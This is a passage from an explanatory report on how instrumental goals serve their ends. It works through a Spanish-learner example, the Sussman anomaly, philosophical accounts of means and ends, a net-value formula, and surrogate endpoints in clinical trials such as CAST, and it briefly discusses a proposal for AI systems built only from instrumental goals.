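Intermediate goals save Ben from comparing every possible plan, just as "get into the car" saved the shopper from working out every sequence of movements. The saving can be large. Suppose he chooses one of three activities each evening. Over ten evenings that makes

3 × 3 × … × 3 (ten times) = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans.

Now suppose he sets himself a goal for the end of the fifth evening, such as being able to introduce himself and ask simple questions. He can then plan the first five evenings to reach that goal and the next five to go on from it, so he has only

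3⁵ + 3⁵ = 243 + 243 = 486 plans to compare.

Splitting the task saves him more than 99% of the work, but if the best ten-evening plan doesn't include learning introductions by the fifth evening, he won't find it. A good subgoal makes planning much easier without ruling out the good plans.

People seem to choose subgoals with roughly this trade-off in mind. In *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, Correa and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory in which a planner picks subgoals that keep the computation needed for planning low while still leading to short routes. They computed the theory's predictions for 11,117 small networks of connected places. They then tested 806 people across 30 such networks. Participants learned to find their way around and answered questions about which places they used as subgoals.

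The answers fitted the theory better than they fitted the rival theories that Correa and colleagues considered. They fitted a simpler rule best of all, and the theory helps to justify that rule. It is to choose the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places. Network researchers call this measure *betweenness centrality*. In a town with a river and one bridge, the bridge scores highly because every trip from one side to the other must cross it. Someone planning a trip across the river can first work out how to reach the bridge, then plan the rest.

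The experiment is better evidence about finding routes than about planning a life, because the participants could learn the whole map and knew exactly where they had to go. Ben has no map of the ways to learn Spanish, but he can still use the same idea by asking which steps nearly all the promising plans share. He will need to say "I didn't understand, could you say that more slowly?" in almost any conversation, so learning that sentence is a good early subgoal. The names of kitchen utensils would help him mainly when he cooks with Ana's grandmother.

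### When good subgoals undo each other

Dividing a task into subgoals works best when finishing one doesn't interfere with another. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described a simple case of such interference, now called the Sussman anomaly. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The builder wants a tower with A on B and B on C. She can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

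The tower has two obvious subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Both are sound, since the finished tower needs both. But if she completes one before she thinks about the other, she has to undo her own work, whichever she starts with:

| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Steps mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C: *first subgoal reached* | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B: *first subgoal reached* | B to the table: *undone* | B onto C |
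| 3 | A to the table: *undone* | C to the table | A onto B: *tower finished* |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B: *second subgoal reached* | |
| 5 | A onto B: *tower finished* | A to the table: *undone* | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B: *tower finished* | |

If she starts with "A on B", A ends up on top of B, which she still has to move. If she starts with "B on C", she buries A under two blocks, because C is still on it. The shortest plan takes three moves instead of five or seven. She takes C off A, which is a step towards "A on B", then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. She should put B on C before A on B, but she has to clear A first, and the subgoal "B on C" gives her no reason to do that.

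She can avoid the problem by asking, before she completes a subgoal, whether doing so would block a step that another subgoal still needs. If it would, she should take that step first.

Ben faces a looser version of the same problem. He wants to feel at ease with Ana's family, and he wants to speak Spanish with them. If he gets to know them first, with Ana interpreting, everyone will get used to talking through her, and he will have to break the habit later. If he stays away until his Spanish is good, he will still be a stranger to them when he arrives in the summer. He would probably do better to start going to lunch now and say a few sentences of bad Spanish every week.

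## Working out how well an instrumental goal serves its end

The arrows in Ben's network show which goals help or hurt which others. To choose between the app, the tutor and the year in Spain, he also needs a rough idea of how much each one would help.

### Poor instruments and harmful ones

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright studied a simple version of this problem in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He argued that to call a knife good is mainly to say that it serves some purpose well. Suppose a cook who wants smooth slices of meat says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. He is assuming that a sharper knife cuts more smoothly, which is a claim about cause and effect, so he could be wrong. But given that he wants smooth slices, it follows that the knife that cuts more smoothly is better for him. A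 very sharp edge is no particular help to someone cutting open the pages of a book, because she has a different purpose.

Von Wright concluded that these judgements are true or false, even though they depend on what the user wants. They can also depend on the user's body. A knife with a small handle may be better for a cook with small hands, and that is a fact about the cook and the knife. But a man who prefers a knife only because it belonged to his grandfather isn't saying that it cuts better, so he can't be mistaken in the same way.

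The same reasoning applies to habits and goals. In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, the next chapter of the book, a man who wants to become a good runner wonders whether to give up smoking. He has to find out how smoking affects his running, and he can do that without asking whether running is worthwhile. His answer may not hold for a runner with a different constitution.

Von Wright also noticed that English has two opposites of "good" for instruments. A poor instrument doesn't serve its purpose well, while a bad one may serve it very well but do unwanted damage. A deaf watchdog is poor, but one that bites the family is bad. A hammer is poor if its handle breaks when someone drives big nails into hard wood. If it damages the wood, people might call it bad, however efficiently it drives in the nails.

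This report calls von Wright's second kind *harmful*, because "bad" is also the natural word for any goal that isn't worth pursuing. It also uses "poor" a little more widely than he did. He thought a poor medicine still does the patient some good, and one that does none is useless. Here a goal is poor if it contributes little or nothing to its end.

### Judging by past success

People often judge a method by how well it has worked for them before. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, turned this habit into a set of definitions based on von Wright's work. Suppose a woman wants to open a parcel, and she can cut the tape with a knife, use scissors or rip the cardboard. For her, each action is:

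- a *candidate* if it has led to an open parcel at least once
- *excellent* if it has led to an open parcel every time she has tried it
- *better* than the other candidates if it has succeeded more reliably than they have
- *good above a threshold* if her record with it meets a standard she has chosen, such as a minimum number of successes, a minimum success rate or both.

The full definitions add that she must expect the action to work again in the near future. She may have to revise her judgement later, because a knife that has opened every parcel so far could still fail on the next one. The definitions also allow for harm. If she steals the knife, it may open the parcel well, but the theft is a serious side effect.

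A short record can be badly misleading. Van Berkel and colleagues imagine someone who throws a dart for the first time and hits the bullseye. His record is perfect, so by that measure throwing darts is an excellent way for him to hit the bullseye. To avoid this, we can require a minimum number of throws. We might also count only his last hundred, since including throws from when he was still learning would understate how good he is now.

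Comparing an action only with its alternatives can also go wrong. Buying a lottery ticket is the only way to win the lottery, so no alternative is better, but almost every ticket loses. Requiring a minimum chance of success would rule out buying one.

A short record is more likely to mislead when someone tries many methods and keeps the best. Suppose Ben tries ten ways of studying for three evenings each, and every method has a 50% chance of working on any given evening. The chance that a particular method works all three times is ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The chance that at least one of the ten works all three times is 1 − (⅞)¹⁰, or about 74%. Ben would probably find a method with a perfect record, even though it was no better than the other nine.

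Even a long record of successes can mislead, because the result might have come anyway. A man who takes a herbal tablet whenever he has a cold will recover every time, but he would have recovered without it. To know what difference the tablet makes, he needs to compare how his colds go with and without it.

### A formula for net value

We already made this comparison in the penicillin example, where we credited the drug only with the difference it made to the sister's chance of living. We can extend the calculation to a goal that Ben might fail to reach and might lose something by pursuing.

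Let *p* be the chance that he reaches the goal if he pursues it, *V* the value of the end, *C* the cost in time, money and effort, and *H* the harm to his other goals. If he reaches the goal, he has whatever chance of the end comes with it. If he fails, he has the same chance as if he had never tried. So:

Value of pursuing the goal = p × P(end if goal reached) × V + (1 − p) × P(end if not) × V − C − H

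Value of not pursuing it = P(end if not) × V

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

**Net value = p × [P(end if goal reached) − P(end if not)] × V − C − H**

The difference in square brackets is the goal's *contribution* to its end. A goal can have a negative net value because its contribution is small, because it uses too many resources or because it does too much harm.

The formula assumes that Ben won't reach the goal unless he pursues it. If he has some chance *q* of reaching it anyway, he should replace *p* with *p* − *q*. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does nothing for the end. This undervalues the tutor, since Ben would learn some Spanish even if he gave up after two months.

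The probabilities also have to describe what the goal causes. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny's example of a boxer who makes the same small movement whenever he is about to throw a punch. Anyone who sees the movement should expect a punch, but the boxer won't land more punches by practising it. Similarly, Ben may notice that people with long streaks on the app speak better Spanish. If that is only because keen learners keep long streaks, a streak won't help him.

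The calculation for Ben's three ideas uses invented numbers. His end is to have a conversation with Ana's family by the summer, which he values at 100. If he adds nothing to what he does now, he has a 0.2 chance of managing it.

| Goal | p | Chance of end if reached | Contribution | p × contribution × V | C | H | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App streak | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
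| Weekly tutor | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Year in Spain | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 70 | −30 |

The streak is a poor goal because, although Ben would very likely keep it up, it would hardly improve his chance of a conversation. The year in Spain is effective but harmful. It would do twice as much for his Spanish as the tutor, and without the harm it would have a net value of 40. The 70 points of harm cover losing his job and missing the Sunday lunches and the evenings with Ana. The cost already includes the money he would spend, so he shouldn't also count his lost savings as harm.

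Since the numbers are guesses, Ben should check how wrong they would have to be to change his mind. He put his chance of keeping up the lessons, *p*, at 0.6, but the tutor would be worth trying at any *p* above 0.24, where the net value reaches zero. The year in Spain would beat the tutor only if its harm were below 22. The streak's net value is so close to zero that a slightly lower cost would make it worthwhile, but even if he were certain to keep it up, it would be worth at most 5 before costs.

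He should also question the value of 100 placed on the conversation, since it is mainly a means to closeness. If the family didn't mind whether he spoke Spanish, that value might fall to 40. The tutor would then be worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 12, just enough to cover the cost.

### What to compare a goal with

Bedke uses a similar formula to measure how strong a reason someone has to take a means. He multiplies the weight of the end by how much the action raises the end's probability, but he argues that we should measure that increase from the worst action available.

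In his example, he wants to finish a paper. His chance of finishing is 0.75 if he stays at home, 0.75 at a coffee shop, 0.5 in the park and 0.25 at the cinema. Suppose he would go to the coffee shop if he didn't stay at home. Compared with what he would otherwise do, staying at home doesn't raise his chance, so it wouldn't count as a means to finishing the paper, even though no other option is better. If he uses the cinema as the baseline instead, he subtracts its 0.25 from each option's chance, so home and the coffee shop each score 0.5, the park scores 0.25 and the cinema scores 0.

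When choosing between options, using the same starting point for all of them matters more than which starting point is used. Subtracting either 0.25 or 0.75 from every chance leaves the options in the same order and the same distance apart. But the choice of starting point does matter when deciding whether a single new goal is worth adding. The park scores 0.25 on Bedke's measure, yet going there lowers his chance of finishing if he would otherwise work in the coffee shop.

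Ben should therefore measure from what he would otherwise do, which is why his calculation starts from 0.2. Bedke objects that on this kind of measure, carrying on as before could never count as a means, even when it is the best one. That is a good objection to defining a means this way, but it is less of a problem for Ben, who wants to know whether to change what he does. If every new goal has a negative score, he should carry on as he is.

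### Why long chains are weak

A chain can be much weaker than any of its links. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the one before it succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

Someone who looked at the steps one at a time might feel confident about each, but the whole plan would fail about two times in five.

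When each step could also happen without the one before it, we have to multiply the contributions instead. Suppose a streak affects Ben's conversation only by making him practise regularly, and practice affects it only by teaching him words. He might put the links at these invented values:

- The streak raises his chance of practising regularly from 0.4 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.5.
- Regular practice raises his chance of learning enough words from 0.3 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.5.
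- Enough words raise his chance of holding a conversation from 0.1 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.2.

The streak's contribution to the conversation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, the figure in the table. The first two links are only 0.5, though they look quite strong, because Ben might have practiced without the streak and learned the words without the practice. The last link is the weakest, because knowing words doesn't give Ben much practice in speaking.

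So Ben would gain little by making the streak longer. Even if a longer streak guaranteed regular practice, the first contribution would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the whole chain's from 0.05 to 0.06. If he found a way of learning words that doubled the last contribution to 0.4, the whole chain's would double to 0.1. He might do this by saying the words aloud in full sentences to Ana.

### Necessary and sufficient goals

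A goal is *necessary* if the end can't happen without it, and *sufficient* if reaching it guarantees the end. Neither property is always a strong reason to pursue the goal, because a necessary goal may contribute very little to the end and a sufficient one may contribute nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the first case with Professor Procrastinate, a character that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented in 1986. A journal asks him to review a book. He can't write the review unless he accepts, but even if he accepts, he very probably never will. His chance of reviewing the book might be 0 if he declines and 0.05 if he accepts, so accepting contributes only 0.05. For the more reliable Professor Dispatch, accepting is just as necessary but might contribute 0.95.

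In the second case, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. She could add a second drug, which would cancel the effect of the first and then combine with it into a third drug that also relieves the pain. Giving the second drug guarantees relief and even helps to cause it. But the patient's chance of relief is 1 with or without the second drug, so its contribution is zero, and giving it would be a mistake if it had even the slightest downside.

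A goal that is both necessary and sufficient for its end contributes as much as possible, because reaching it raises the chance of the end from 0 to 1. Such goals are rare outside simple tasks. For most goals, Ben has to ask what would happen if he reached them and what would happen if he didn't.

### When one goal changes the value of another

The first few efforts towards an end often contribute more than later ones. Suppose a country fires interceptors at a nuclear missile, and each has an even chance of destroying it. The first raises the chance of stopping the missile from 0 to 0.5. The second helps only if the first misses, so it raises the chance to 0.75, and a third would raise it to 0.875. Each interceptor adds half as much as the one before, even though all are equally effective.

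Ben would also see falling returns from extra lessons. Suppose he already sees the tutor every week and has a 0.7 chance of a conversation. A second weekly lesson might raise that chance to 0.8. With the same cost of 12 and the same 0.6 chance of keeping it up, the second lesson's net value would be 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 − 12 = −6. One lesson a week is therefore a good goal for him, but adding a second is not, even though it is just as well taught.

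Two goals can also make each other more useful. If Ben had the tutor as well as the app, the extra words from his streak might raise his chance of a conversation from 0.7 to 0.8, and the streak's net value would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 4. He can't add up the net values in the table, because each was calculated as if he pursued that goal alone. He should recalculate the value of each goal whenever he adds or drops another.

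### How close to the end a goal should be

Goals close to a person's immediate actions are usually easy to control but weakly linked to the end. Ben can almost always open an app, but opening it does little for his Spanish. Goals close to the end have the opposite problem. If Ben could chat with a Spanish-speaking stranger for ten minutes by June, he would almost certainly manage with Ana's family, but he can't make that happen just by deciding to.

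The formula multiplies the chance of reaching a goal by its contribution, so a goal in the middle can beat both. Suppose Ben has a 0.3 chance of reaching the ten-minute chat, and reaching it would raise his chance of talking with the family from 0.2 to 0.9:

- App streak: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Weekly tutor: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Ten-minute chat by June: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The tutor is the best option here, but Ben could also use the chat to check whether the lessons are working. The chat doesn't help him decide what to do this evening, so he also needs a goal he can act on right away.

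People can also often plan goals close to the action without thinking about the whole chain, which is another advantage of such goals. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes a machine that lays rails to move a cart of titanium, which it needs for a space probe. The machine can work out how to lay the next few rails mostly without considering what the titanium is for. This works as long as its options are narrow enough that none could ruin the larger plan. Likewise, Ben can choose between two vocabulary apps without thinking about Ana's grandmother, but he needs to think about her when choosing between an app and a year in Spain.

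### Facts or beliefs?

A woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate whether an instrumental goal is coherent from whether there is a reason to pursue it. Her goal of mixing the bottle's contents with tonic fits her desires and beliefs, so it is coherent in a sense. But on a view based on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to mix the drink, because she wouldn't get what she wants.

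Van Berkel and colleagues judge how well an instrumental goal serves its end by what the person believes, because they want to explain how people choose, and people can choose only on the basis of what they have experienced and what they expect. Von Wright goes by the facts, since he allows that someone can choose the instrument they think is better and be wrong. He calls this the difference between the real and the apparent good.

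Both answers are useful, and the formula can give either, depending on the probabilities used. We can use it to judge whether the woman's choice made sense, given her own probabilities, or whether the goal would serve her end, given the best evidence anyone has. Bedke similarly suggests that a person's own probabilities may suit her decisions and our praise or blame, while objective ones may suit advice. A friend who knew about the petrol would be foolish to call mixing the drink a good idea because the woman believed the petrol was gin.

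This report calls a goal poor when the goal would in fact do little for its end. The woman could still be reasonable to pursue a poor goal. From her own point of view, she can't separate what is true from what she believes, but she can check her beliefs. Sniffing the bottle takes almost no effort and could save her from drinking petrol.

### How much of a reason passes to the means

Philosophers also ask how strongly a reason to pursue an end supports taking the means to it. If Ben has a good reason to talk with Ana's family, does he have an equally good reason to see a tutor?

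One answer is that the full strength of the reason passes to any necessary means. This is hard to accept in the case of Professor Procrastinate, who seems to have much less reason than Professor Dispatch to take on the review. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a more cautious answer. According to his Facilitative Principle, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one of the plans that would help us do it, but only one. The principle doesn't specify how strong that reason is.

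According to Bedke, Kolodny thinks you have a reason to take an action only if there is some chance that it *helps to bring about* the end. Bedke thinks the reason depends only on how much likelier the action makes the end, and he uses a missile example to show the difference. One interceptor is already in the air, with a 0.5 chance of stopping the missile. Firing a second would raise the chance of stopping it to 0.75. You could instead send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a 0.4 chance of disabling the missile before the first interceptor arrives. This would raise the total chance to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

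The second interceptor can help only if the first misses, so it has just a 0.25 chance of stopping the missile, while the pulse has a 0.4 chance. If we went by the chance of helping, we would send the pulse and be more likely to let the missile through. Bedke is right that this would be a mistake, because the end is to stop the missile and it doesn't matter which device stops it. He allows that Kolodny may mean "helping" broadly enough for the two views to agree.

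A harder question is whether people should treat their own future behaviour as a fact to predict. Bedke treats it this way. In one of his examples, he has a 0.5 chance of finishing his paper if he stays at home, since he may well play video games. If he goes to the park, he will get injured and have a 0.75 chance of finishing the paper in hospital. On these figures he has more reason to go to the park, even though he would be certain to finish if he stayed at home and worked. Bedke replies that "stay at home and work" can be included as a separate option, and may well then be the best one.

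Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle that if someone ought to do something, he also ought to take the necessary means. On his view, Procrastinate ought to write the review, so he ought to agree to write it. If he also ought to decline, he couldn't do everything he ought to do. In *Transmission Failures*, White (2016) argues that this defence fails because it relies on principles that we shouldn't accept without qualification, including the principle that a person can always do everything he ought to do.

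For practical purposes, it seems better to predict what someone will actually do than what they would ideally do. If Procrastinate accepts and never delivers, the editor will have lost months in which somebody else could have reviewed the book. But people can also try to raise a low chance of following through. Ben has a 0.6 chance of keeping up with the tutor, and paying for the lessons in advance might raise it to 0.8. If the price were the same, the tutor's net value would rise from 18 to 28. Ben should consider paying in advance as a separate option before deciding he is too lazy for lessons.

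None of this shows that the end is worth pursuing. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, took it for granted that simply having an end doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, disagreed with Raz on other points but was sure he was right about this. A madman who wants a nuclear war above all else may know exactly which button would start one. With his values, pressing the button would get a very high score, because the formula measures how well a goal serves the person's own ends, not whether he should have different ones.

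### Do instrumental goals come with limits?

The formula subtracts harm as a last step, as if harm were separate from the goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that some limits on harm are already part of what it means for a goal to be instrumental.

They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But he has no cocoa powder, and while he is out getting some, he would mind a great deal if he smashed the eggs or wrecked the oven, because he can't bake the cake without them. He wants the cocoa only for the cake, so the errand comes with an unspoken condition that he shouldn't make the other steps much harder.

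The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who forgets this condition. Kenny wants to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. A giant loaf would achieve the subgoal "bake a loaf", but it would leave no flour for the cake. If he checks only that subgoal, he ruins the display.

In a restaurant, the condition covers more. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she shouldn't waste ingredients that any dish might need. Other chefs are working towards the same end, so she should also put the eggs back where they can find them. Clean plates and empty counters are useful for almost every dish, so she has a reason to leave some for the others.

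Wentworth and Lorell then suggest, much more boldly, that engineers could perhaps build an AI system whose goals were all of this kind, with no terminal goal at the top. It would avoid interfering with things that are useful for most goals, so it would mostly stay out of people's way, whatever they wanted. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a direction for research and haven't worked out exactly what such a goal would be.

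Readers of the post objected that the chefs look after each other because they share an end, and that nothing in the argument gives a chef a reason to be considerate to people outside the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell accept that she might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that the same things are useful to nearly everyone, so that she would avoid harming the driver by leaving those things alone. One reader replied that the chefs' limits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Others pointed out that fighting an opponent gives an agent a reason to wreck the opponent's plans, and that an agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not need to leave them room.

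Another objection applies even when everyone shares an end. Closing a restaurant for renovation stops every chef's work for weeks but helps the restaurant in the long run. If "don't make the other steps harder" were a strict rule, nobody could renovate. Strict limits might even paralyse an agent, since almost anything it did would get in the way of something. The reply in the discussion was that the limits needn't be strict and might be better described as something like prices. The renovation would then be worth doing if its benefits outweighed the disruption to the chefs' work.

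With that change, the argument is convincing for goals that serve the same end, and it fits the formula. The damage one step does to the others belongs in *H*, where the person can weigh it against what the step gains. The missed Sunday lunches would therefore count against the year in Spain even if Ben cared only about being close to Ana's family. But his savings and job serve other ends, so he will protect them only if he cares about those ends too.

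## When reaching the instrumental goal does not bring the end

Ben's figures for the tutor depend on his being right about why lessons lead to conversation. If he is wrong, he could attend every lesson and still have little to say at lunch in the summer. A link between a goal and its end can fail in four ways:

- The goal and the end have a common cause, and neither produces the other. Children with many books at home may read well mainly because their parents read to them, so a delivery of 500 books might change little.
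- The action that reaches the goal harms the end by another route. A man takes a sleeping pill so that he will be alert for an interview. He sleeps for eight hours, but the pill leaves him drowsy.
- Someone reaches the goal in an unusual way that breaks the link. A student who wants to learn to write hands in an excellent essay, but her brother wrote it.
- The goal covers the wrong period or quantity. A family keeps each week's food bill low by buying small packets, and spends more over the year.

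Any of these can happen the first time someone reaches the goal, whereas other links hold until someone pushes the goal too hard.

### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress these extra beats, hoping to prevent sudden deaths.

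They had two good reasons to expect this to work. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier research in which patients with more than 10 extra beats an hour had a fourfold higher death rate. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes a plausible mechanism, which is that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping blood.

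Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular heartbeats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives, and earlier trials of such drugs had failed to show that they reduced sudden deaths in the long run.

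The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran a large trial to settle the question. As NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains, it worked like this:

1. Doctors recorded each patient's heartbeat for at least 18 hours. They looked for people who had at least six extra beats an hour and a weakened heart, but few or no symptoms.
2. Patients tried the drugs openly. They could continue only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%.
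3. The investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who got which.

By March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients, and 1,727 of them had responded well enough to continue, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had already achieved the instrumental goal, suppressing extra beats, in every patient who entered the main trial. This made the trial an unusually direct test of whether achieving that goal saved lives. If it did, fewer patients should have died on the drugs than on placebo.

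Instead, more than twice as many died. Echt and colleagues assigned 432 patients to encainide and 425 to its placebo, and 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo. These are the combined results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
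| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, a difference of about 48 deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the drugs had no effect, a gap as large as the one in deaths from irregular heartbeat would occur about four times in 10,000.

The investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. They kept testing moricizine, but stopped that early too, because more patients were dying on it than on placebo.

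The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeat, which doctors had hoped to prevent, and Echt and colleagues could not explain how. Fainting, heart failure and several other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for those and for extra beats would have thought the treatment was going well.

Philosophers disagree about the lesson. Readers often take Howick's account of the case to show that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle which kind of evidence is better. The original argument for the drugs also used both kinds, combining the fourfold death rate with the theory about fibrillation. Doctors lacked a large enough experiment that suppressed the extra beats and counted the deaths.

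The result also has limits, because an instrumental goal that fails to serve its end in one group of patients may still serve it in another. The *Preliminary report* left open whether the result applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that the trial justified a prominent warning against flecainide for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result to people with quite different heart conditions.

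### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 10 of every 1,000 with few. If a drug suppresses the extra beats in 1,000 patients who had many, we cannot conclude that their deaths will fall from 40 to 10.

But a badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death. Suppose this common cause accounts for 20 of the 30 additional deaths, and the extra beats themselves cause only 10. Suppressing the beats then prevents 10 deaths and leaves 30. If another effect of the drug causes 40 deaths, the total is

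40 − 10 + 40 = 70.

The drug suppresses the extra heartbeats, yet 30 more people die. Extra beats were correlated with death and did cause some deaths, but the correlation couldn't show how many deaths suppressing them would prevent, or what else the drug would do.

In the formula for net value, suppressing the beats adds 0.01 to a patient's chance of surviving the year, while the drug's other effect subtracts 0.04. The patient doesn't need to weigh survival against his other goals, because the drug makes survival itself less likely.

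The same instrumental goal can be worth pursuing by one method and not by another. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 50 trials that tried to lower cholesterol with diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and overall deaths by 30%.

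An intermediate result can be almost useless as evidence that a treatment works, even when it seems closely tied to the disease. HIV destroys CD4 cells, which are part of the immune system, so early trials of HIV drugs often judged treatments by the number of these cells. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 major trials up to 1993. The treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death in eight of them, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of those eight. But the count also improved in six of the eight trials where the treatment did not help. So the treatment worked in 7 of the 13 trials with a better count (54%), compared with 8 of all 16 trials (50%).

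### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call an intermediate result a *surrogate endpoint* when they measure it in place of the outcome patients care about. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict test for when this is legitimate. Under this test, once we know the intermediate result, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help us predict the final outcome.

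If *S* is the intermediate result, *T* the final outcome and *x* the treatment, a simple version is:

**P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)**

Prentice's own version uses rates over time:

λ_T{t; S(t), x} = λ_T{t; S(t)}

Here λ_T is the rate at which the final outcome occurs at time *t* among patients who haven't yet had it, and S(t) is the history of the intermediate result up to time *t*.

To see why this works, we can split a patient's chance of dying according to the intermediate results he might have:

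P(death | treatment) = sum over intermediate results of [P(death | result, treatment) × P(result | treatment)]

If the criterion holds, the treatment does not affect the first probability in the brackets. It can change the death rate only through the second, by changing which intermediate results patients get. A treatment that does not change those results therefore cannot change the death rate.

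The reverse inference, from a changed intermediate result to a changed death rate, needs two more assumptions. The intermediate result has to predict death, and the changes in risk must not cancel out, as they would if a drug lowered it for some patients and raised it equally for others. Even then, the criterion covers only whether there is an effect, not how big it is.

The invented heart drug clearly fails. Among patients with few extra beats, 70 in 1,000 die if they take it and 10 in 1,000 die if they don't. Knowing that a patient has few extra beats is not enough to predict his risk, because it also matters whether he takes the drug.

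A surrogate that works for one set of treatments may not work for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a suitable measure for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Researchers might judge a campaign against lung cancer by how many people gave up smoking, but that count would be no use for judging a pill meant to protect smokers.

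It can also be hard to define the intermediate result. Prentice considers whether trials of breast cancer screening could count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting to count deaths. If the definition is too narrow, screening might prevent deaths among women who never count as having advanced cancer, and the trial would miss this. If it is too broad, some women with "advanced" cancer will have better chances than others because screening caught it earlier.

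Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. Data on both the surrogate and the final outcome can show that a surrogate fails the standard, but he thought researchers would typically also need to understand the biology to argue that one meets it. Few everyday goals could pass such a strict test either, but the idea behind it is still useful for judging them. A goal is a safe stand-in for its end only if the end is equally likely however someone reaches the goal.

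### Getting into the car with a steam shovel

If the shopper in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* tore off her car door with a steam shovel, she could get in, but the car might no longer be drivable. Normally, getting in lets her drive to the shop because the usual ways of getting in leave the car working.

Nobody makes this mistake with a real car, but Yudkowsky thinks people make it in abstract discussion, where they can start to treat an instrumental goal as if it mattered apart from its end. The mistake is also easier to make when the damage is hard to see, as it was with fluoride's effect on bones.

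Older women with thin bones break them more easily, so doctors looked for ways to make bones denser. Sodium fluoride does this. In a trial that Fleming and DeMets describe, 202 women with osteoporosis took either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but brittle.

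Dense bone is normally strong, but the bone these women gained was not. If a drug strengthened bones but also made people dizzy, so that they fell more often, a doctor might keep the drug and treat the dizziness. With fluoride, there was little point in keeping the extra density, because density gained this way did not protect the women.

Ben could just as easily keep his streak without improving his Spanish. If he asks a flatmate to tap through a lesson while he is away, the streak will continue but he won't have practised. When he estimated how much the streak would help him, he assumed he would do the lessons himself.

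### The wrong period or the wrong quantity

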